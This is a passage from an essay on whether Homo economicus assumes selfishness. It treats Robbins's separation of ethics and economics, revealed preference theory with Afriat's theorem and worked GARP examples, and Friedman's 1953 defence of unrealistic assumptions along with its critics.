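Some of Laera's other complaints do not apply to Robbins. Laera says the definition leaves out conflicting ends, but Robbins wrote that means can be scarce even when a person's ends are inconsistent. Laera also says economic man treats work as only a cost, which unemployed people rarely do. That is a fair criticism of Mill, whose seeker of wealth dislikes work, but Robbins's worker may care about the work itself and the prestige or shame that comes with it.

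Laera's best point is that Robbins treats ends as unaffected by the means people use to reach them. Wicksteed's doctor is a counterexample, because he at first treats patients to earn an income but comes to want them to get well. An economist who takes valuations as data can record this change after it happens but cannot foresee it. If a policy alters what people want, a forecast that holds their wants fixed will go wrong. Economists therefore have a reason to include ends in their analysis, and they can do so without saying which ends are good.

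### From a neutral theory to a separate science

Robbins drew a much larger conclusion in his final chapter, that economics and ethics could be associated only by "mere juxtaposition". Many economists had argued for moving money from rich to poor on the ground that a pound gives a rich man less satisfaction than it gives a poor one. Robbins replied that nobody can test how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, so the argument rests on a value judgment and has no place in science. Wicksteed had no doubt that a halfpenny meant more to a poor man than to a rich one, and had denied only that market prices show this.

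Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, finds two arguments for the separation and rejects both. The first is Weber's, that an economist can study how to reach an end without judging the end. Mongin replies that modern economists reason from preferences and constraints, not from ends to means. Knowing that Crusoe wants a fence and good fires does not tell an economist how to divide the wood. The economist also needs a ranking of all the possible combinations, such as a long fence with small fires or a short fence with large ones.

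When a client states only some ends, the economist has to construct the ranking by adding principles such as transitivity. Mongin regards each such principle as arguably a value judgment. Even the argument that transitivity protects people from losing money, he says, makes an assumption about their ends, that they do not want to lose it.

Robbins's defence still holds for an economist who assumes transitivity to predict what buyers will do. The economist may be wrong about the buyers but is not recommending anything to them. The defence fails when an economist constructs a ranking for a government and removes its inconsistencies, because the economist is then deciding what the government ought to want.

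The second argument is the principle, which philosophers credit to David Hume, that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Mongin accepts the principle but denies that it separates economics from ethics. It implies that economists who start with purely factual assumptions will reach no ethical conclusions, but it does not require them to start that way. An economist could include "we should try to maintain full employment" among the assumptions and reason just as strictly. Mongin borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who observed that conclusions about hedgehogs do not follow from premises that never mention hedgehogs, yet nobody infers from this that hedgehogs need a separate science.

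Robbins therefore needs another reason for keeping value judgments out. The most likely one is that people cannot argue rationally about them. Robbins comes close to saying so when he writes that a disagreement about ends is "a case of thy blood or mine". Mongin replies that most ends are also means to something else, so people can argue about them rationally. In the 1970s, for example, economists debated at length whether central banks should increase the money supply at a fixed rate.

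Robbins complained that readers thought he wanted economists to keep quiet about public affairs. He had written that a botanist may have views on the layout of gardens even though botany is not aesthetics, and he wanted economists to think hard about ethics. Scarantino accepts that some of the critics of the 1930s misread Robbins, but argues that many disagreed with him about whether economists could or should keep values out of their science. Scarantino also argues that this question is still open. A person can accept everything Robbins says about altruists and ascetics and still side with his critics on this question.

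### Was selfishness ever the core?

Hudík puts Robbins in a long tradition, arguing that selfishness was never at the core of Homo economicus. Classical economists assumed that Homo economicus desired wealth, but Richard Whately, who taught Nassau Senior, wrote in the early 1830s that wealth has no closer connection with covetousness than with charity. Later economists described how he allocates scarce goods, and still later ones required only that he be consistent. Hudík therefore thinks the critics are attacking a straw man.

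Alfred Marshall, whose textbook dominated English economics for decades, supports him in part. Marshall wrote in his *Principles of Economics* that some economists had tried to build a science around an economic man who pursues money selfishly, but had never really treated him as perfectly selfish, since they assumed he would toil to provide for his family. Marshall's account also shows that economists did attempt such a science, and that their economic man was selfish only outside his family.

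Hudík names the exceptions himself. John Elliott Cairnes identified the desire for wealth with self-love, which Hudík calls a slip of the pen because the rest of Cairnes's writing does not bear it out. He admits that Edgeworth and William Stanley Jevons meant what they said, but argues that other approaches soon replaced theirs. His defence is reasonable for Cairnes but weaker for Edgeworth, who called self-interest the first principle of economics and so seems to have put selfishness at its core. Hudík's footnotes also list a 1971 passage by Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn, both leading theorists of competitive markets. He says that such references have become rarer, but gives no count.

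George Stigler, a Chicago economist and historian of economic thought, is the most awkward exception. Hudík accuses John Ruskin of ignorance, but he cannot say the same of Stigler. Ruskin was proud of having read no economics except *The Wealth of Nations*. In 1980 Stigler described economic man as somewhat selfish, concerned with his own welfare, his family's and that of a few associates. Hudík attributes this description to Stigler's wish to keep the theory from becoming a tautology. If any motive can enter the utility function, an economist can explain whatever people do by saying that they wanted to do it.

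Hudík thinks Stigler worried too much, because inconsistent choices would still refute the model. But he concedes that such tests are difficult and that one can always interpret the results to fit the model. So his history is most convincing as an account of how economists defined Homo economicus after Edgeworth. When Stigler had to say what people want, he chose self-interest with some concern for family.

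## Revealed preference: choice described without motives, from 1938

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson challenged Robbins's view of choice with a theory of consumers that relied only on what people buy and the prices they face. Economists now call this method revealed preference. It seems to give defenders of Homo economicus a simple answer to their critics, since an economist who never mentions motives can hardly be assuming selfish ones.

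### Samuelson's axiom

By the 1930s economists had largely stopped treating utility as a quantity of pleasure. Samuelson wanted to go further and drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as quoted in Guala's *Preferences* (2019). According to Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), most economists then thought that nobody could measure utility, and Samuelson concluded that it was a shaky foundation for a science.

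Paul Samuelson replaced utility with a condition on purchases, now called the weak axiom. If a shopper buys basket A when he could have bought basket B instead, the axiom requires that he never buy B when he can afford A. Anyone with his receipts and the price lists can check this without asking him anything.

The weak axiom yields most of what economists had derived from utility, but not all of it, because it compares only two baskets at a time.

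| Day | Coffee | Tea | Cocoa | Buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2 | £1 | £3 | Coffee |
| 2 | £3 | £2 | £1 | Tea |
| 3 | £1 | £3 | £2 | Cocoa |

Suppose a buyer takes coffee on day 1 when he could have had tea, tea on day 2 when he could have had cocoa, and cocoa on day 3 when he could have had coffee. No two of these days break the weak axiom, because he never buys tea when he can afford coffee, cocoa when he can afford tea, or coffee when he can afford cocoa. But no ranking of the drinks fits all three choices, because together they form a circle.

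Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with a stronger axiom that rules out circles of any length. He also proved that anyone who obeys it behaves as if maximising a utility function. As Beck observes, a programme meant to remove utility from economics ended up supplying the tools for working out utility functions from choices. Guala cites some historians who doubt that Samuelson ever meant to abolish preferences. The phrase "revealed preference" does not appear in his 1938 article. He introduced it only ten years later.

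### Afriat's theorem

Houthakker's result concerns how a person would choose at every possible set of prices, but economists observe only a limited number of choices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what they can infer from a limited number.

Suppose we observe a person's purchases on several occasions. On occasion t the prices are pᵗ and the person buys the basket xᵗ, which costs pᵗ·xᵗ (the sum of each price times the quantity bought). We can compare xᵗ with another basket y.

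- If y would have cost no more than xᵗ, then xᵗ is *revealed preferred* to y, written xᵗ R y.
- If y would have cost strictly less, then xᵗ is *strictly* revealed preferred to y, written xᵗ P y.

The strict relation holds when the person could have bought y and had money left over, since they could have spent it on a little more of everything. If more is better, that larger basket is better than y, and the person chose xᵗ over it.

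The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out xᴷ P x¹ whenever x¹ R x² R … R xᴷ. It allows cycles made up entirely of R, because a person may be indifferent among all the baskets in them.

Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) prove Afriat's result in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. A finite set of purchases passes GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function could have produced it. Increasing means that more of every good is better, and concave means that a blend of two baskets scores at least as high as the average of their scores.

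A person with such a function must pass. Each R in the chain means that utility does not rise from one basket to the next, and the closing P means that the last basket has more utility than the first. The first basket would therefore have more utility than itself, which is impossible.

Afriat's surprising discovery was that the converse holds too. When the choices pass GARP, it is always possible to find a number uᵗ for each purchase and a positive number λᵗ, which acts as the value of an extra pound on that occasion, such that for every pair of purchases

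uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

A computer can find these numbers quickly. The utility of any basket x is then the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all occasions.

The theorem needs one assumption about what people want, which is that close to every basket there is another that the person would like better. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without this assumption, any purchases would fit a person who is indifferent between all baskets. The assumption excludes a hermit who has everything he wants, so the theory is not completely neutral about ends, but the restriction is very mild. It allows the person to want the better basket for himself or for somebody else.

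### Four people and two budgets

The same method works for gifts if we treat the money a stranger receives as one of the goods a person can buy. Suppose budget A has 100 tokens, each worth 1 to me if I keep it or 1 to a stranger if I pass it on. Budget B has 60 tokens, each worth 1 if kept or 2 if passed on. The economists James Andreoni and John Miller later gave people choices of this kind in a laboratory.

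Each outcome is a pair (me, stranger) showing how much each of us receives. On budget A, an outcome takes my amount plus the stranger's amount in tokens. On budget B, it takes my amount plus half the stranger's, because the stranger gets 2 from each token.

| Person | Choice from A | Choice from B | Cost of the B choice on budget A (100 tokens) | Cost of the A choice on budget B (60 tokens) | GARP |
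|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | (100, 0) | (60, 0) | 60: affordable | 100: too dear | Passes |
| Altruist | (0, 100) | (0, 120) | 120: too dear | 50: affordable | Passes |
| Equal-splitter | (50, 50) | (40, 40) | 80: affordable | 75: too dear | Passes |
| Erratic giver | (20, 80) | (50, 20) | 70: affordable | 60: just affordable | Fails |

The egoist's choice from budget A, (100, 0), is strictly revealed preferred to his choice from budget B, (60, 0), because he could have had (60, 0) on A with 40 tokens left over. The reverse does not hold, because (100, 0) is out of reach on B. The equal-splitter passes in the same way. The altruist's choice from B, (0, 120), is strictly revealed preferred to his choice from A, (0, 100), because he could have had (0, 100) on B with 10 tokens left over but could not have had (0, 120) on A.

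On budget B the erratic giver could just afford (20, 80) and took (50, 20), so he likes (50, 20) at least as much. On budget A, (50, 20) would have left him 30 tokens, enough to raise it to (65, 35), which gives both people more. He took (20, 80) instead, so he likes (20, 80) strictly more than (50, 20). No ranking in which more is better is consistent with both choices.

The erratic giver, who is generous on one budget and fairly selfish on the other, therefore violates GARP, while the complete egoist and the complete altruist satisfy it. A spiteful person, who wants money and also wants the stranger to have none, would make the same choices as the egoist and pass as well. GARP is neutral about ends because it tests only whether a person's choices are consistent, whatever that person wants.

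The example also depends on the budgets, whose lines cross at (20, 80). If the lines did not cross, nobody who spent all their tokens could fail the test, so a pass is stronger evidence when the budgets make failure easier.

### Dollars and utilities in the prisoner's dilemma

People often use the prisoner's dilemma to argue that rational people are selfish, or that rationality defeats itself. Both arguments tend to confuse money with utility. Suppose Ann and Bob each decide privately whether to cooperate or defect, and they receive these sums in dollars, with Ann's listed first.

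| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann cares only about her own dollars, she defects, because that gets her $5 instead of $3 if Bob cooperates and $1 instead of $0 if he defects. Bob reasons the same way, so they get $1 each when they could have had $3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose that Ann values each of Bob's dollars at three-quarters of one of her own, as one of Edgeworth's sympathetic bargainers might. If Bob cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 to her, and defecting is worth 5. If Bob defects, cooperating is worth 3.75, and defecting is worth 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. She cooperates whatever he does, so her utilities do not form a prisoner's dilemma, even though the dollar payoffs do. The claim that a rational Ann must defect for the money therefore assumes the self-interest model.

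The game theorist Ken Binmore rejects attempts to show that rational players would cooperate in a true prisoner's dilemma. In *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he holds that the standard analysis is trivial, because defection follows by definition once the payoffs record everything a player cares about. To fill in Ann's payoffs, we find out what she would do if she knew that Bob was going to cooperate. If she would defect, we write a bigger number for defecting than for cooperating. We then do the same for the case where she knows that Bob will defect. If the result is a prisoner's dilemma, we have already established that she would defect in both cases.

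The argument still needs one small step, from what Ann does when she knows Bob's choice to what she does when she doesn't. This step requires a principle of consistency, that if she would choose the same action whatever Bob chose, she also chooses it before she finds out. The principle is very plausible, but it is an assumption about Ann, so "by definition" is a slight exaggeration.

Binmore's argument assumes nothing about Ann's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all have less success than if they had not pursued them individually. Suppose Ann raises money for lifeboats and Bob for guide dogs, and each can pay for advertisements that lure away the other's donors. With suitable payoffs, both will advertise, and both the sailors and the blind will be worse off than if neither had. Like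 Wicksteed's trustees, who drive hard bargains for somebody else, Ann and Bob are competing on behalf of others.

On this argument, the dollar table alone no longer predicts anything. If people cooperate when playing for dollars, a game theorist can conclude that the dollars were not their utilities. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks cooperation refutes game theory, but the theorist then has to learn the utilities some other way, and people's choices in the game can't reveal all of them. Ann's utilities rank the outcome where both cooperate above the one where both defect, but she never chooses between those outcomes because she controls only her own move. We could have her choose between a button that pays both people $3 and one that pays both $1, but receiving $3 from a button may not be the same to her as receiving it because Bob trusted her.

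Problems like this led Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, to argue that economists should abandon the concept of revealed preference. He thought they had turned a reasonable demand, that economic theories be testable, into an unreasonable one, that economists never refer to what goes on in people's minds.

### How much does consistency explain?

A theory open to any motive is not quite the tautology that Stigler feared or the empty theory that critics often describe. Two choices by the erratic giver were enough to refute the claim that he ranks outcomes consistently and prefers more to less.

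His choices could still count as consistent, though, if the outcomes were redescribed, as they were for Hausman's Jack. He may dislike gifts that the experimenter doubles because he thinks the stranger has not earned the bonus, in which case the same payoffs are different outcomes on the two budgets. Amartya Sen's examples of choices that depend on the menu raise the same difficulty.

Hudík conceded a more damaging complaint, that consistency contributes little to the explanation. We can see this by asking what the equal-splitter would do with a third budget, C, of 60 tokens, each worth 2 if he keeps it or 1 if he passes it.

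If he really wants equality, he will keep 20 tokens, pass 40 and reach (40, 40). But Afriat's method can build another utility function from his first two choices. Take u = 20 and λ = 1 for the choice from A, and u = 0 and λ = 2 for the choice from B. Both of Afriat's inequalities hold, since 0 ≤ 20 + (80 − 100) and 20 ≤ 0 + 2 × (75 − 60). The utility of any outcome is then the smaller of

me + stranger − 80 and 2 × me + stranger − 120.

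The highest score on budget A is 20, which (50, 50) reaches, and the highest on budget B is 0, which (40, 40) reaches. So this function explains the two choices perfectly. Yet a person who had it would want the total to be as large as possible, counting his own payoff double until it reached 40, and would have no interest in equality. On budget C he would keep everything and end with (120, 0).

GARP doesn't settle which of these predictions is right. Given his first two choices, it rules out any choice from C that leaves him with less than 40. For example, choosing (20, 50) when (40, 40) is available would be inconsistent, because on budget B he chose (40, 40) when he could have had (20, 50) with 15 tokens to spare. Every division from (40, 40), an equal split, to (120, 0), complete selfishness, is consistent with his earlier choices, so GARP excludes a third of the possibilities. To narrow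 the prediction further, we need to know, or guess, what he wants.

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on how organisations make decisions, argued in *Rationality in Psychology and Economics* (1986) that economists' conclusions usually come mostly from the assumptions they add about what people want and believe, and very little from the assumption that people maximise utility. He compared two theories of the business cycle. In Keynes's theory, workers confuse a change in money wages with a change in what their wages will buy. In Robert Lucas's theory, businessmen confuse a general rise in prices with a rise in the price of their own product. People in both theories are otherwise rational, and the added mistake produces the slump.

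Kenneth Arrow made a similar case in *Rationality of Self and Others in an Economic System* (1987). He thought that the assumption of rationality is weak by itself, and that economists make it useful by adding strong assumptions, especially that people are all alike. Without such additions, a market of perfectly consistent people can respond to prices in almost any way, because their differing tastes and possessions can add up to almost any total demand.

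Arrow also doubted that economists need utility maximisation to explain behaviour. He suggested a theory of habit, in which consumers respond to new prices by changing their purchases as little as possible. Suppose a man with £100 buys 50 loaves and 50 pies at £1 each. (The numbers are not Arrow's.) Pies rise to £3, and the nearest basket he can now afford is 40 loaves and 20 pies. Then pies return to £1, and the nearest basket that uses up his £100 is 60 loaves and 40 pies. His income and the prices are the same as at the start, so someone with a single favourite basket for that budget would have gone back to 50 loaves and 50 pies. The man's choices still satisfy GARP, which counts his first and last baskets as equally good.

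Simon and Arrow are right that consistency by itself predicts little, but combined with enough well-chosen observations it narrows the possibilities a good deal. In a lecture for the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, Richard Blundell took up the charge that a revealed preference test gives no precise predictions when people pass and no useful diagnosis when they fail. He reported that newer methods put tight limits on how demand will respond to a change in prices, and can describe how people's tastes are shifting when the test fails. Consistency by itself still does not settle whether the equal-splitter is fair-minded.

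### Choices depend on beliefs too

Even a single choice may mislead us about a person's ends. In an example from Guala, two diners with different preferences both go to a pizzeria called Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he likes it best. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes, perhaps wrongly, that it is closed tonight.

Hausman and other philosophers think this refutes the idea that preferences simply are choices. An economist can work out Tony's preferences from his choice only by knowing his beliefs, and his beliefs only by knowing his preferences. Samuelson avoided the problem by considering shoppers who know exactly what they are buying. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, thinks Hausman concedes too much and argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew the beliefs, because belief and preference together are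 not sufficient for choice.

The token budgets have the same problem. Suppose a generous person keeps all 100 tokens because she suspects that the experimenter invented the stranger. An economist who calls her selfish is mistaken, and analysing more of her choices might not reveal the mistake, because a suspicious altruist and a trusting egoist could keep making the same choices indefinitely.

Hausman therefore treats a preference as a state of mind, like the one that kept Bonnie at home to babysit. His view is neutral about people's ends, but it implies that they really do form such all-inclusive rankings in their minds, and psychologists could find that to be false. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, also defend the reality of preferences and compare them with electrons, which scientists cannot observe directly either. They count a state as a preference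 because of its role in producing action, whatever it is made of.

### Mindless economics

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), Gul and Pesendorfer responded to colleagues who hoped that psychology and brain scans would improve the theory of choice. They argued that the standard theory makes no claims about the brain, so only evidence about choices can refute it. They had no objection to economists taking ideas for their models from psychology, but thought that the models must be judged by how well they describe choices.

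Bryan Caplan, in a post for Econlib (2006), found the logic of Gul and Pesendorfer's argument sensible, since nobody would let a study of cats overturn a theorem about prime numbers, but he complained that they came close to making economics separate from psychology by definition. Burkhard Schipper objects from within the theory. In *How mindless is standard economics really?* he argues that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices, because some of its content could not be revealed by any general procedure for eliciting choices.

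Gul and Pesendorfer seem to make economics as neutral about ends as it could be, and they also opposed economists who wanted to act as therapists and improve people's preferences. But they are neutral only in that they say nothing about ends, and many defenders of Homo economicus want more than that. When Becker wrote that the people in his models could be selfish, altruistic or spiteful, he was talking about motives. If preferences are only patterns of choice, "altruist" can mean no more than "person who passes tokens". An economist who holds this view cannot tell a generous person from a timid one who expects the experimenter to disapprove of greed. Nor can he assure a critic that the model allows for kindness rather than just behaviour that looks kind.

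### Choosers without minds

Guala treats preferences as dispositions, like the solubility of salt. He rejects the views that they are choices and that they are always states of mind. Salt dissolved in water long before anyone knew about ions, and we can know that Tony tends to avoid pepperoni pizza without knowing whether the cause is nausea, deliberate thought or habit. The cause can differ from case to case. Behaviour alone does not reveal the disposition, because the disposition depends on beliefs.

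He thinks that in some cases no psychology lies behind it. He compares a committee hiring a lecturer with a buyer considering three ranked cars.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comfort** | X | Y | Z |
| **Speed** | Z | X | Y |
| **Price** | Y | Z | X |

To save effort, a car buyer comparing two cars picks the one that is better on more qualities. X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price, so her choices go round in a circle. If three committee members rank three candidates the way comfort, speed and price rank the cars, majority voting produces the same circle, even though each member's ranking is consistent. Helping the buyer think it through might make her choices consistent, but the committee would have to change its voting rules.

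Economists routinely apply the theory of choice to households and firms, and biologists have applied it to animals. Mice working for different kinds of water demand less as the work increases, and hermit crabs given electric shocks are slower to abandon a good shell than a poor one. Guala matches the discipline to the kind of agent, with "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

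On this account, neutrality extends beyond Becker's list of motives, since a chooser need not have any. The ranking that describes a household's choices may not match the preferences of anyone in it. In Guala's example, Vince likes the mountains, Margie likes the sea, and the family spends half of each holiday in each place. An economist who concluded that someone in the family loves variety would be wrong, but would still correctly predict next summer's holiday.

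### Coffee, tea and the description of options

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, revives the behavioural view on better grounds than Samuelson had. Her example is a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea another day because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", the woman's choices are inconsistent. To make them consistent, an economist has to describe the options in more detail, for example as "coffee on a day with no meeting".

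Thoma thinks the woman likes coffee and wants to stay calm, but has nothing in her mind as elaborate as a ranking of coffee without a meeting against tea before a meeting. On this view, the detailed preferences of economic theory are a way for economists to summarise her choices, and to learn her reasons we have to look at the simpler desires behind them. Thoma sees a great advantage in this, because the theory can cover choices made out of habit, impulse, duty or calculation, provided they are consistent.

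*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) answers the argument from belief. Thoma concedes that economists must describe the options as the chooser believes them to be. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, the economist should not record a taste for wasabi. The only facts about minds this brings into economics are facts about beliefs, so a preference can remain a pattern of choice.

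Beck doubts that the facts can be limited in this way. Thoma's rule is to include a feature in an option's description whenever the chooser's belief about whether it is present would change the choice. But the features that change people's choices are the ones they care about, so an economist who follows the rule is in effect collecting information about motives. The rule also brings back the objection that the theory is empty, because it would include the doubled tokens in the description of the erratic giver's options, and his choices would then count as consistent.

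Critics also argue that a preference cannot explain a choice if the two are the same thing. "She took coffee because she prefers coffee" would then mean that she took coffee because she takes coffee. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation can work without naming a cause, by bringing many separate facts under one pattern, as a single utility function may do for hundreds of purchases.

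Beck wants more than that. Suppose we have watched the coffee drinker only on days without meetings, and have given her a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. The function summarises everything we have seen, but Beck points out that if it is also supposed to describe how she makes decisions, it is false, and it will predict wrongly the next day she has a meeting. Thoma could reply that the function is wrong on her view too, because a preference covers the choices a person would make as well as those we have observed. But then an economist needs some reason to believe the pattern will continue in circumstances nobody has observed, and the obvious place to look is in what the coffee drinker wants.

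## Friedman's test by prediction and its critics, from 1953

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the Chicago economist Milton Friedman argued that the only way to test a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with what happens, and that it is a mistake to ask whether its assumptions are realistic. Robbins had defended economists by denying that they assume selfishness, whereas Friedman argued that they may assume something they know to be false, provided the predictions are good enough.

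Friedman was writing during a dispute about how firms make decisions. According to the textbooks, a firm that wants the largest possible profit expands until the cost of making one more unit equals the revenue from selling it. In 1939 the Oxford economists R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch reported that most of the businessmen they interviewed instead set prices by adding a margin to average cost. In 1946 the American economist Richard Lester asked manufacturers how they decided how many people to employ, and their answers also conflicted with the theory. Friedman thought that testing the theory by asking businessmen how they decide was about as good as testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians why they had lived so long.

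### Where a formula works

Friedman held that a prediction tests a hypothesis only if it concerns "the class of phenomena the hypothesis is designed to explain". Economists designed the theory of the firm to explain prices and quantities in markets, so what managers say about their reasoning is not evidence against it. The test is also comparative, because a hypothesis that sometimes fails may still do better than its rivals.

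Friedman's first illustration was the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body falls ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. A ball dropped from a 100-foot roof should land after 2.5 seconds, and a real ball takes very nearly that long, although the air presses on it at 15 pounds per square inch. The formula fails badly for a feather, and it also fails for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. By the formula, that ball should fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds, but a real ball takes noticeably longer.

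The air is thinner at 30,000 feet than at street level, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth there, yet the formula for falling bodies does worse. Friedman concluded that we can find out where a formula works only by trying it, not by measuring how false its assumptions are. He wrote that "the assumptions are false for a feather because the theory does not work".

Friedman acknowledged that physicists have a more general theory, which accounts for air resistance and explains the errors of the simple formula. The general theory is often not worth the trouble of using, but it lets a physicist predict, without a test, that the simple formula will fail for a feather.

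Friedman went further in the essay's most quoted sentence, writing "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". He reasoned that an important hypothesis explains a great deal with very little. It has to leave out nearly everything about the situation, and its success shows that what it left out did not matter.

### Leaves, billiard players and firms

Friedman's next example was the hypothesis that each leaf on a tree places itself as if it wanted as much sunlight as possible, knew the laws of optics and could move at once to any free position. This correctly predicts that foliage is usually denser on the south side of a tree, and that the difference will shrink or vanish if something shades that side. Leaves don't want or know anything, but the hypothesis is only that they end up where they would if they did.

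Friedman preferred the ordinary explanation, that leaves grow better where there is more sun, because it belongs to a wider theory that has survived many more tests. Another reason to prefer it is that the two hypotheses agree about trees that stay put, but only the ordinary one is right about trees that have been moved. If a gardener turns a potted tree round one evening, leaves that could move at once would rearrange themselves as soon as the sun came up, while real leaves need weeks of growth.

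Friedman argued that a good billiard player plays as if he could solve the equations for the path of each ball. If asked how he does it, the player may say that he just figures it out, and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck. Friedman was still confident that the assumption would predict the player's shots, because he thought that someone who could not get roughly the right answer by some means would not be an expert.

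Friedman argued that businessmen similarly behave as if they knew their costs and demand and calculated the most profitable output, though they may be following habit or guessing. Through what he called "natural selection", a firm prospers and grows if it happens to do what a calculating firm would do, and otherwise loses money and eventually closes.

Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) had already worked out a version of this argument, but Alchian's aim was to do without the assumption that firms maximise profit. He thought it gave no guidance to anyone facing an uncertain future. Suppose one plan will earn between £90 and £110, and another anything from a loss of £60 to a gain of £300. The second has the higher average and the greater risk, and it makes no sense to ask which of them maximises profit.

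A firm does not have to maximize profit to survive, either. It only has to make some profit, and for that it only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, in which somebody wins even if everyone loafs.

Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be a day later, although no traveller planned anything. If the stations were on another road, the traffic would be there instead, without any traveller having changed route. The same thing can happen to firms. Suppose some bakers knead by hand and others by machine, and wages rise until the hand-kneaders lose money and close. Bread-making as a whole then uses less labour, just as it would if every baker had worked out the cheapest method.

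So Friedman can use selection to predict the direction of a change without assuming anything about motives. He cannot use it to show that firms reach maximum profit, because the market can select only from methods that somebody has tried. Luck also affects which firms survive. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins every working day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. A firm's long survival is therefore weak evidence of good management.

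The argument also does little to show that people are selfish. Selection depends on a firm's accounts, so a bakery whose owner gives the profits to an orphanage can survive as well as one whose owner spends them on personal luxuries. The argument is even weaker outside business, because competition does not bankrupt parents who spend their money on their children and replace them with more selfish ones.

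### "Selfish and money-grubbing"

Friedman took up the old complaint that economics is gloomy because economists treat people as "selfish and money-grubbing". He did not deny the charge, but replied that such criticism is "largely beside the point" unless the critic can show that a hypothesis without this assumption gives better predictions over as wide a range of phenomena.

Friedman supported this with the example of a wheat market. A completely realistic theory of it would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes, the size of his family and the chemistry of the soil. Nobody wants such a theory, and critics ask only for assumptions that are more realistic than the present ones. Friedman asked how they would know which details to add. It seems obvious that a theory of business should include costs and leave out eye colour, because costs make more difference to what businessmen do.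 In Friedman's view, we learn this only by seeing which details improve the predictions.

The same assumption can predict well for one problem and badly for another. Friedman was willing to predict how a permanent rise in the cigarette tax would affect shop prices by treating the makers as perfect competitors, meaning firms that sell identical goods and are each too small to affect the price. That assumption would have misled an economist during the Second World War, when the government capped cigarette prices while costs rose. Perfect competitors would have cut production, but production rose substantially. Friedman thought each company had been protecting its brand and market share.

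Friedman's reply to the charge of selfishness requires critics to offer a model that predicts better, and they can sometimes do so. Adding Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy to the self-interest model produces a rival with one extra number to estimate. The rival will always fit past behaviour at least as well, because the self-interest model is the case where that number is zero. A fair comparison therefore has to test both models on behaviour that was not used to estimate them.

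Friedman did not always apply his own test. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, points out that Friedman dismissed Edward Chamberlin's theory of monopolistic competition, in which each firm sells a slightly different product, partly because it was inspired by a wish for more realistic assumptions. Friedman did not show that its predictions were worse than those of the older theory. He did complain that it offered no way to analyse a whole industry, which is at least a complaint about missing predictions.

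An economist can escape criticism altogether by moving between Robbins's defence and Friedman's, using selfishness to get a prediction and then, when challenged, saying that the theory doesn't assume it. Anyone who relies on Robbins's claim that the theory covers altruists has no right to predictions that hold only for egoists. An economist who instead follows Friedman in treating selfishness as a useful fiction has to show that the predictions succeed.

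### What "unrealistic" means

In 1962 the American Economic Association held a session on Friedman's essay, with Ernest Nagel, Paul Samuelson and Herbert Simon among the speakers. Nagel, a philosopher of science, said Friedman had used "unrealistic" in several senses without distinguishing them.

An assumption may be unrealistic because it is incomplete. "This trader wants a high price for his wheat" leaves out his eyes and his affection for his mother, but it may be true. An assumption may also be unrealistic because it is false, or very probably false, as "this trader wants nothing but money" is. A third kind of unrealistic assumption describes a pure case that never occurs, such as a vacuum, to state a law about what would happen there.

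Every statement is incomplete, so Friedman was right that complete realism is impossible, but this does not justify false statements. His wheat market example, in which a completely realistic theory would have to include the traders' eye colour and the type of soil, shows only that a theory must leave things out. His leaf example assumes that leaves know optics, which is false. Mäki likewise distinguishes failing to tell the whole truth from failing to tell nothing but the truth.

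Friedman's best reply is that people who say traders want only money usually mean that traders' other wants hardly affect the price, and that only predictions can settle whether this is so. It is a good reply, but it replaces the false assumption with a different one that may be true.

Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman's "On the methodology of positive economics" ("F53")*, finds two kinds of falsehood in Friedman's examples. For the falling ball, the physicist simplifies a real cause and ignores the others, but can add them later to improve the answer. For the leaves and the billiard player, Friedman replaces the real cause with a different one that has the same effect. Small corrections cannot turn an account of leaves that calculate into an account of how leaves grow.

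The assumption of self-interest is nearly true of a farmer who cares mostly about his income and a little about his customers, just as the assumption of a vacuum is nearly true of Friedman's ball falling through air. An economist can correct the model by raising Edgeworth's coefficient a little above zero. The assumption is false of Wicksteed's trustee, who holds out for the highest price entirely for somebody else's sake. As with Friedman's leaves, which are treated as if they sought sunlight, the model predicts his price correctly by assuming a motive he does not have.

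### Samuelson's F-twist

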